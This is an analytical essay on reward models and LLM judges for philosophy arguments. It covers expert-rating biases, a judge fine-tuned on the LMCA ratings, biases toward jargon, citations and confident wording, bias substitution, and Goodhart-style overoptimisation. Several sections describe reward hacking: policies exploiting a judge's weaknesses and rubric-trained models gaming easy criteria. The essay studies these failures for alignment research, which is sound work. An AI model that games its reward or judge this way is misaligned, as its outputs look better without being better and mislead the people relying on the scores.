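Raters could agree because they share skills or because they share tastes. The four main raters wrote the dataset paper together, and by August 2026 all four worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of the positions in the dataset is a blog post by Oesterheld. The raters' agreement is therefore weak evidence of how philosophers with different training would rate the same critiques, though this doesn't make their ratings bad. Cooper and colleagues concede that their results on what causes disagreement might have differed with other raters.

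Cooper rated nearly every item, so the ratings reflect an even narrower range of judgement. A single rater probably applies a rubric more consistently than a crowd would, which makes the ratings easier to learn from. But a model that learns to predict them can also learn any quirks in Cooper's judgement.

Other researchers already use the data to evaluate models, so any quirk in the ratings can affect their results too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles, then used LMCA to check whether this had affected the models' conceptual reasoning, and found little change.

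Some evidence suggests that the ratings are not just one person's taste. Cooper and colleagues tested about forty models with a simple prompt and scored them by weighted pairwise ranking error. This measure compares how the model and the expert order two critiques of the same position. If the orders differ, the error is the difference between the expert's two marks. Cooper gave the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so reversing them gives an error of 1, while reversing two critiques marked 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The average error was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5.

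More capable models generally agreed better with Cooper, although the researchers hadn't trained them on these ratings. This is decent evidence that the ratings don't reflect a purely personal taste, because a model would struggle to guess one person's quirks from a short prompt. It is only weak evidence against a taste that Cooper shares with many other people who write about philosophy online, since models have read a lot of their writing and could guess that taste much more easily.

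### Scores and the estimated ceiling

The public leaderboard uses a simpler measure. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, defines the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall marks and the experts' average overall marks, times 100. Because the score is a correlation, marking every critique 0.2 too high does not lower it.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' marks are somewhat noisy. They combine LMCA with two smaller benchmarks into a single index with an estimated ceiling of about 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, and DTBench, which tests its grasp of decision theory, make up 20% each. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points.

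Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. If Opus 5 did about as well, its index score implies that it averaged about 68 across LMCA and the consistency test, where the ceiling is about 89. The index scores of leading models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

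That ceiling limits how well a model can match these raters, but a judge could have better taste than they do. The estimate comes from how closely the experts agree, so their disagreements count as noise and everything they share counts as signal, including any shared preference for certain framings or objections. A judge would lose points for noticing a flaw that all of them had missed. A score of 85 would therefore show that model error was close to its minimum, but rater error could still be large.

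### Training the judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, describes an attempt to build something close to a reward model from these ratings. The researchers started from Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. They then averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. This method gives the same score every time and takes little compute, which matters if a judge has to score many drafts during training.

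Skipping the reasoning raised ranking error modestly. In a small test before any training, Qwen's error was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic, the figures were 0.065 and 0.050. Perhaps a stronger model gains more from stopping to check an argument.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the expert ratings by moving its probabilities for each critique towards a bell curve centred on the expert's mark. If they had trained only the model's average mark to match the expert's, it could have predicted a middling mark by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest. The bell curve also penalises near misses only lightly, which makes sense because the experts' marks are uncertain.

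They repeated this on five different splits of the data into training and test sets, and the trained judge did better than the untrained model on all five. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, even though both models could reason before answering. One of the splits had only 343 training critiques, so a small amount of expert work was enough to improve the judge.

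Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, 100 critiques had an expert mark of 0.1 or lower.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Untrained: average score | Untrained: scored 0.9 or above | Trained: scored 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model would make a bad reward model because it gave top marks to nearly a third of the worthless critiques that language models had written. A policy trained on its scores could get high rewards for writing similar critiques.

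One possible reason for the gap between 29% and 10% is that the untrained model rates fluent, confident prose highly, whatever the argument. Another is that the dataset's creators deliberately kept some model-written critiques that LLM judges had overrated. The researchers mention both explanations but consider the selection fairly weak, because nobody chose critiques on the basis that this particular model overrated them. The size of the gap is also quite uncertain, since the percentages correspond to about 17 and 4 critiques in a single test set.

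The zeros in the last column could also come from a judge that marks everything down, although doing so equally wouldn't improve the ranking, and the trained judge's ranking did improve. A more worrying possibility is that the judge learned to mark down anything that sounds like a language model. The model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, so a judge could order many pairs correctly just by recognising who wrote them, which is the kind of shortcut Cooper and colleagues warned about.

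### What survives rewording

The researchers tested the judge on reworded versions of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it can't simply have memorised phrases that mark a critique as good or bad.

The untrained model's scores had also barely changed with rewording, which complicates the idea that it was overrating fluent prose. Either its high scores for worthless critiques depended on something deeper than wording, such as the kind of objection a critique made, or the rewritten versions were just as fluent and confident as the originals.

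The researchers also translated the critiques into Mandarin, which changes the wording more thoroughly. The results were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. The researchers suspected they had stopped training too early, so they trained for longer on one split. They used fewer critiques for this run because they set some aside for validation.

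| Ranking error on one split | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Trained for 3 passes on 343 critiques | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Trained for 12 passes on 262 critiques | 0.053 | 0.055 |

With longer training, the judge did almost equally well in both languages. This is only one split, but it is the strongest evidence that the judge learned more than English style.

Rewording and translation are poorly suited to the harder question of whether the judge learned good reasoning or merely fashion. A paraphrase of the sleepwalker argument would still open by turning from metaphysics to practices of blame and cite Strawson. Technical terms and hedges can have close equivalents in Mandarin. So each of the four fashion cues could remain after rewording or translation, and the fashionable framing and the citation would normally remain after both.

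Paraphrasing also preserves the choice of objection. If someone reworded the bad Aunt Dahlia critique as "there is a moral claim hidden in the first premise", it would still be a familiar objection aimed at the wrong premise. A judge that detected the mistake would score both versions low, and a judge that rewarded familiar objections would score both high, so both judges would pass a test of whether scores stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that their judge could be relying on superficial cues that survive paraphrasing.

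A more informative test would repeat the sleepwalker comparison on the judge, for instance by adding a famous citation to a weak critique and checking whether the score rises. Another test would take a standard objection that works against one argument and apply it to a similar argument where it fails.

Even a judge that passed those tests would be limited, because success is always measured by agreement with the expert ratings. Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so the judge was probably trained and tested mostly on Cooper's ratings, though of different critiques. If Cooper overrates a certain kind of objection, a judge that does the same will have a lower error on the test set. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can reduce the model's error on unseen critiques, but it can't detect errors in the ratings themselves. Comparing the judge's ratings with those of philosophers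 outside this group would be a first step toward finding such errors.

Scoring existing critiques is also much easier than scoring critiques from a policy trying to get a high score. The trained judge gave none of the 100 worthless critiques a score of 0.9 or above, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If it were 1%, the highest-scoring of 100 worthless drafts would score at least 0.9 about 63% of the time. Training a policy would select much more strongly than this for whatever kinds of critique the judge overrates.

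Cooper and colleagues already have a method for grading new arguments automatically, which they describe as fairly accurate. One model writes a new critique of an LMCA position, and a second model grades it using the rubric and the existing rated critiques of that position. Cooper and colleagues use this method to measure how well models argue, but it could also provide a training signal with little extra work. The researchers who trained the Qwen judge suggest optimising models against such judges as the next step. They expect reward hacking, where a policy exploits a judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better, to be a major challenge.

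## Reward models that favour jargon, vagueness, citations and confidence

The Qwen judge is one small model trained on one circle's ratings. Researchers know far more about the general-purpose reward models and LLM judges that developers already use. These models mostly score chat answers, so the findings don't apply directly to philosophy, but they do show which fashion cues a reward model can learn from ordinary preference data. The evidence fits the worry about jargon and vagueness fairly well. The evidence on citations has largely reversed since 2024, and the evidence on hedging has always suggested that these models prefer confidence.

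### Pairs that differ in one feature

Answers full of jargon are often longer and better informed too, so a correlation between jargon and reward doesn't show which of these qualities the model rewards. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building pairs of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. They tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, by which they mean many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

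To make a jargon pair, they had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer in technical vocabulary, and then rewrite that version in plain language. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, because any rewrite makes small unrequested changes and this way both answers have them. In one example, a remark that exercise helps with blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

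They used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were online workers who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. The vagueness pairs were answers to research questions about language technology, so the researchers judged those themselves. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs.

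The reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. They chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, compared with 21% for people. On average, then, the models had almost no preference for or against jargon, which most readers disliked.

The reward models also often preferred jargon where most people did not. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, while a model that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree on about 49%. They did as badly on vagueness, choosing the vague answer about 61% of the time and again disagreeing with people on more than half of the pairs.

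The result for lists matters most for philosophy. The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often, so the measured error was the smallest of the five. But the error is measured against people's preferences, so if all the raters shared a taste for fashionable philosophy, a reward model that learned that taste would also show hardly any error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the pairs. The judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, much more often than the reward models did, while people chose it about half the time.

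### How the taste gets in

Some of the bias was already in the training preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 0.18 and 0.64. The gap for jargon is less than half of the 0.4 in the earlier hypothetical about famous citations.

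Jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data but only 21% of the time in the controlled pairs. The researchers suggest that jargon is easier to notice when nothing else differs. In ordinary answers, jargon may also tend to come with knowledge, so raters who pick the better-informed answer often pick the one with more jargon. If so, the raters did nothing wrong, and the reward model learned a real association but applied it to answers where the jargon didn't reflect any extra knowledge. Across all five features, the average correlation with choices on the controlled pairs was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

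By the earlier definitions, this is model error, because people don't endorse the preference when they see it in isolation. The error was visible because the human judges disliked jargon. Specialists hardly notice that "regulative control" is jargon, so the same reward model might appear to have no jargon bias if the judges were philosophers.

### Retraining on altered pairs

As a remedy, the researchers in the same study took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and put the new pairs into the training data with the preference unchanged. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to make a difference.

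For jargon, the reward models chose the altered answer about 26 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with people fell by 17 points. For vagueness, the drops were 30 and 23 points. Length bias improved less, and disagreement there fell by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. When the researchers treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose jargon just over 23% of the time, close to the 21% rate for people. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%.

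Disagreement rose for lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). Both rises could be due to chance, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. They suggest that the models originally favoured these features no more than people did, so the extra training made them favour the features too little.

The same difficulty would arise in philosophy. In the new pairs, jargon always appears in the losing answer, so the model can learn that all jargon is bad, not just unneeded jargon. But the method doesn't depend on philosophers disliking jargon. Someone only has to decide beforehand that adding it to a weak argument earns no credit, so this is one of the few remedies that could reduce rater error as well as model error.

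### When fixing one bias feeds another

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the corrected reward models but didn't train a policy against them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can go wrong during policy training, because a policy that can no longer earn reward from one cue may earn it from another.

Researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a widely used reward model. They did four runs with no length penalty, four with a moderate penalty subtracted from the reward, and four with a strong one.

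| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and neither did sycophancy, as far as the researchers could tell. Training without the length penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The proposed explanation is that the penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and the reward model scores the remaining confident answer highly.

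That explanation fits the small rise in confidence, but it is less clear that it explains the large fall in accuracy. A model under pressure to be brief may also have less room to work out an answer. The result comes from one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could easily differ with other models.

The paper's mathematics is clearer about when substitution should happen. Measure each cue in standard deviations of the starting model's outputs, suppose the cues vary together along bell curves, and let the reward add a fixed weight for each. With a KL penalty of strength β, training moves the average of cue 2 by

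(w₂ + ρ·w₁) / β

where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights and ρ is the correlation between the cues. Removing the reward for cue 1 therefore changes cue 2 by −ρ·w₁/β. Cue 2 goes up only if ρ is negative, which means that outputs with more of one cue tend to have less of the other.

In a hypothetical philosophy case with invented numbers, a reward model gives 0.4 for each standard deviation of jargon and the same for name-dropping, and β is 1. The developers notice the jargon and add a penalty that exactly cancels its reward.

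| Correlation between jargon and names | Jargon, before → after | Name-dropping, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.2 → −0.2 | +0.2 → +0.4 |
| 0 | +0.4 → 0 | +0.4 → +0.4 |
| +0.5 | +0.6 → +0.2 | +0.6 → +0.4 |

In the first row, the penalty reduces jargon but doubles name-dropping. This would happen if writers used the two as substitutes. A writer who wants to sound at home in the free will debate can use the term "regulative control" or mention John Martin Fischer, the philosopher who introduced it, and may not do both in a short text. But specialist papers tend to contain many technical terms and many names, which would put philosophy in the last row, where penalising jargon also reduces name-dropping. Measuring the correlation between the two in a few hundred of the starting model's arguments would show which row applies.

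Correcting a single bias is riskier with best-of-n, because the selection pressure stays the same and shifts to whatever the score still rewards. Suppose quality, jargon and name-dropping are independent and count equally towards the score. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts then averages about 1.02 standard deviations above the mean on each. If the developers remove the reward for jargon, the highest-scoring draft averages about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean on both quality and name-dropping. The correction improves the arguments but also increases name-dropping, even though name-dropping is independent of jargon.

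Lamparth and colleagues use "substitution" more broadly than this, to mean any change in another bias, including a decrease, as long as true quality doesn't improve.

Their main theorem concerns how developers check a correction. It describes four cases with different starting models but the same reward model, correction and test answers. Any score computed on those answers is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Yet training against the corrected reward raises true quality in two cases and lowers it in the other two, because the starting models differ in which features occur together in their outputs. The proof assumes that the test answers differ from what the starting model would write, which is normal for a public benchmark.

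The theorem applies to tests such as RewardBench, so the retrained models' good results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* can't rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to rule it out. They advise training a policy against the corrected reward, or running best-of-n with it, from at least two different starting models, and measuring several other biases in the outputs. For philosophy, the measurements would have to cover names, framings and hedges. A result that showed no substitution would still apply only to the features measured, which may not include later fashions.

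### Invented and irrelevant references

The best-known test of how citations affect LLM judges is by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book reference, a web address or a quotation, added it to one of two answers, and counted how often the judge kept its verdict. ChatGPT kept 66% of its verdicts, compared with 91% when it was asked again with no changes. Claude 3.5 kept 87%, compared with 92%. In one case study, a judge openly favoured answers for their citations, which were fake.

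A changed verdict doesn't show whether the judge moved towards the answer with the citation or away from it, though such changes are usually taken as evidence that judges favour citations. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran the test with newer judges and added the invented citation to each answer in turn. They also found that most citations in the released 2024 data belonged to other answers, apparently because of a mix-up, so they generated new ones. The figures below show the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the answer with the citation.

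| Judge | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

Only the oldest judge rewarded the citations. The others marked them down, and the 2026 models mostly did so more heavily than GPT-4o. This may be good judgement rather than bias, since a judge has reason to distrust an answer that includes an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela about the moment when a bird leaves the nest. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle the question.

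The reference to Strawson in the sleepwalker argument is real but unneeded. The closest match to this case is a smaller test in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), which added genuine references on the general topic to the end of each answer. The references didn't raise the scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which often took marks off for them as "unnecessary". But a list at the end is easy to spot, and a policy in training would learn to work the name into the argument instead.

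Reward models themselves have had less attention. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested seven of them by adding authoritative references to the worse of two answers and removing them from the better one. This reversed about 3.5% of initially correct verdicts for the two most robust reward models and 12.4% for the most affected. Even the small figures may overstate the bias, because any rewriting changes some close verdicts. For one of the two most robust models, across all nine biases that apply to reward models, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right.

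Judges still respond to labels that signal authority. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and answers labelled as new (2025) over the same answers labelled as old (1950). On creative writing, the date label shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. This preference for recent answers is about the closest these experiments come to showing a preference for fashion. Checking the facts doesn't always prevent deference to authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed for itself that a database transfer had worked, then failed the run because a supposed expert had said otherwise.

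A source's prestige may affect reward models less than authority in general. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that adding citations to a claim made seven models hallucinate more, but that the prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, so this is only weak evidence about reward models.

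On this evidence, a developer who prompts a current model to grade philosophy needn't worry much about invented references, but a judge fine-tuned on philosophers' ratings could still learn their preference for citing Strawson.

### Hedging

Most research on reward models suggests that a policy trained on philosophers' ratings would hedge too little, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the reward model had learned philosophical fashion.

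In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine language models to answer exam questions and express their certainty. The models used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The researchers traced the overconfidence largely to RLHF, and found that the people who supply the preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty. In a related experiment with obscure capital cities, people relied on an answer about 90% of the time if it sounded sure or didn't indicate confidence either way, but chose to look it up about 90% of the time if it began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

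Reward models seem to have absorbed this. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports that making the better answer hesitant and the worse one confident flipped between 6% and 28% of the reward models' correct verdicts, and more than 18% for five of the seven models. The length-penalty experiment also fits, since its policy drifted towards confidence.

Philosophers may reward hedges that ordinary raters punish. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania has no use for a "perhaps", because the answer is settled. But philosophers still dispute whether blame requires the ability to do otherwise, and they learn early that a flat assertion on such a question invites a counterexample, so they may read "plausibly" as a sign of competence. If so, a reward model trained on their ratings would reverse the usual bias towards confidence, and no one could have predicted this from the existing studies.

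Alternatively, the worry may be wrong about hedging. The philosophers who called GPT-4 "cowardly" wanted more commitment, and hedges earn very little credit under the rubric for the rated critiques.

A third reading, which seems at least as likely as either, is that reward models penalise hedging words but reward non-committal content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the same kind of model that marks down "maybe" tended to choose the vague answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are penalised less in training data because they are harder to prove false, which is also what makes a strategic hedge useful. A policy under this pressure would drop "it would seem" from the sleepwalker argument and confidently write that responsibility is multifaceted and involves control, character and social practice. Lambert's observation that early chat models hedged too much may partly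 describe this kind of evasion.

To decide between these readings, researchers would need philosophers and ordinary raters to judge the same arguments without knowing who wrote them. Each argument would come in a plain version, a version with blanket hedges ("plausibly", "it would seem"), and a version that makes the same points vaguely but confidently. If philosophers pick the blanket hedges over the plain version more than half the time and ordinary raters don't, the first reading is right. If both groups prefer the plain version, the worry about hedging words is wrong, and the vague version would show whether raters reward confident vagueness instead. A fourth version, with a hedge that names the weak premise, would test whether philosophers who like hedges prefer the informative kind. Some existing work couldn't answer this with any number of raters. The test prompts in *The Judge Can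 Debias Itself* (2026), for example, add scholarly jargon and fake citations to wrong answers while making the right ones casual or hedged, so a judge's preference could come from any of the changes.

About 200 independent judgements per comparison would be enough to detect a 60% preference four times out of five. A rough first look would take very little work, because the dataset from Cooper and colleagues already has separate marks for strength, centrality and overall quality. A researcher could take critiques with equal marks for strength and centrality and check whether the hedged ones got higher marks for overall quality.

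## Experiments on optimising too hard against a reward model

The harm from a reward model's biases depends on how hard developers optimise against it. Researchers have studied this by optimising harder and harder against one reward model and checking the outputs with a better judge. The outputs usually improve for a while and then get worse.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further gains, and under the heaviest optimisation people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

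### A large model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues measured such curves more precisely, using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of the raters. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each. The gold model then scored the resulting policies' answers on a scale where the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

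Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the score climbs and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, and its predictions held when they tested it on a run of 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

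As an example of the best-of-n curve, the table below uses the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.15.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The curve is quite flat near the peak. Sixteen drafts give 90% of the largest possible gain, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is loses little by stopping early.

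Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to make them worse. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods look more alike when one plots the gold score against the small reward model's score.

Some of the individual choices behind the averages were odd. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 drafts, but a muddled sentence about a tornado from 100. It scored the tornado sentence far above the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23), while the gold model scored it far below (−0.34 against 0.48).

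### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and their gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score.

That threshold probably doesn't apply to philosophy today. The Qwen judge improved after training on only 343 critiques. Recent models have learned a lot about judging arguments before fine-tuning, while the GPT-3 models that Gao and colleagues used had to learn nearly everything from the comparisons.

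In this experiment, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the more capable policy did not find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this, because neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically. Current models are far more capable, so the warning matters more now than in 2022.

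The KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, though the researchers suspect that other training settings could change this result.

A common remedy is to stop periodically, collect fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. If the labels came from a panel of philosophers, fresh ones would correct the reward model's mistakes about what the panel likes, but not mistakes in the panel's own judgment.

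### A toy model of fashion

All these curves concern model error, but a similar calculation can show what a bias in the ratings themselves would do. Suppose that experts rate arguments by the rule

rating = quality + 0.5 × fashion

and that the reward model has learned this rule perfectly. Quality and fashion vary independently along bell curves, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so if fashion has standard deviation s, best-of-100 raises quality by

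2.5 / √(1 + 0.25s²)

| Result of best-of-100 | Fashion varies little (s = 1) | Fashion varies a lot (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in quality | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Rise in rating | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Share of the rise in rating that comes from quality | 80% | 20% |

An unbiased rating would have raised quality by 2.5. The biased ratings still raise it in both columns, and drawing more drafts would raise it further, so a taste for fashion doesn't make expert ratings useless. But the experts see twice as much improvement in the right-hand column as in the left, even though the arguments there improved only half as much.

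Gao and colleagues derive the same result for a reward model whose score is the gold score plus independent noise. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Noise of this kind alone would never make the gold score fall. It did fall in their experiments, so there must have been another cause.

Some scoring errors don't slow improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a panel that is equally generous to every argument does no harm. With other errors, a score can rise without any improvement. The paper cites a prompt change that raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23% to 80% by mimicking vocabulary, while precision at identifying defects didn't improve.

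### When quality falls

Quality can fall if fashion displaces argument, which the toy model represents as a negative correlation between quality and fashion. With s at 4, best-of-100 lowers quality whenever this correlation is below −0.5. At −0.6, quality drops by 0.3 while the rating rises by 4.0. With s at 1, quality never falls, however negative the correlation, because fashion has too little influence on the ratings.

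Bell curves with a fixed correlation give either a steady rise or a steady fall. A rise followed by a fall requires the trade-off to worsen along the way, and a word limit could easily cause this. In a 500-word argument, the first few citations might replace only filler, but later ones have to replace something useful, such as the reply to the best objection.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove an extreme version of this. In their model, an AI divides limited resources among several things that people value, but its objective leaves some of them out. If the optimisation converges, the omitted things end up at their lowest possible level. Expert ratings of philosophy capture at least some of its quality, but they might leave out a part of it, such as originality. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same framework,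 finds conditions under which an objective can cover every valued attribute and still be disastrous. This doesn't mean that training on expert ratings would produce such an objective.

In medicine, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied policies trained on grading rubrics that add up points for separate criteria. The policies learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by collecting points on easy ones. Their answers covered more, but were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that the training hadn't used. Grouping the criteria into sets that an answer must satisfy together made the answers more appropriate without reducing coverage.

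The toy rating is also a sum, so enough fashion can make up for any flaw in the reasoning. The rubric from Cooper and colleagues is safer in this respect, because a critique that refutes nothing starts at zero however well the rest of it reads. This works only if raters notice the failure.

Quality can also stop improving if the most extreme scores come almost entirely from fashion. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains some pattern of names and terms that earns a huge bonus of 20 to 2,000 points. A best-of-100 sample has only a 1% chance of including such a draft, so selection still mostly favours quality. A best-of-100,000 sample will almost certainly contain several, and the one with the largest bonus will win, whatever its quality. The average quality of the winner then falls back to about that of a random draft.

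Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. If extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies get enormous rewards while being no better than the starting model, even under a strict penalty. Two open reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, so they suspect that the gold scores in the 2022 experiment fell because error and quality weren't independent. That makes displacement the more likely danger. Capping the score also prevents runaway bonuses, and the Qwen judge's scores are already capped at 9, but a capped score can still reward fashion at the expense of argument.

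Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n, average true quality changes direction at most once as the number of drafts grows. So once quality has peaked, more drafts won't bring it back. The theorem applies only to averages, and the score on a single riddle can go up and down several times. They also offer a way to find the turning point, but it needs true scores for a sample of outputs, which philosophy lacks.

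A reward model's errors matter most among the highest-scoring outputs. In best-of-100, the winner is almost certain to come from the top 10% of drafts by the reward model's score. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model that ranks the top tenth correctly can guide training almost as well as a perfect one, even if it misgrades the rest. A reward model that reverses the order of the top outputs may look fine under light optimisation and then fail badly under heavier optimisation.

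The Qwen judge learned to stop giving top marks to worthless critiques, but its ability to tell a good critique from an excellent one is less tested. A policy's further progress would depend on that ability. Taste may also influence the experts' ratings most when they have to make this distinction, since they can settle the easy cases by pointing to a plain mistake.

### How much more data would help

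If model error causes the fall, collecting more ratings should help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much it helps in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they sampled up to 8,192 drafts per question and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

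The peak rose roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peaks, far more than formulas proportional to M or √M did. A formula proportional to log M fit nearly as well, and for the smallest reward model the data don't distinguish between the two. Under either formula, each tenfold increase in data raises the peak modestly.

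The theory behind the formula is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts. If only a fraction p of them are relevant to a new question, the data can at best identify the best of about 2pM texts, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The KL divergence K sets a separate limit of √(2K). So the gain in gold score, in standard deviations, is at most

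√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

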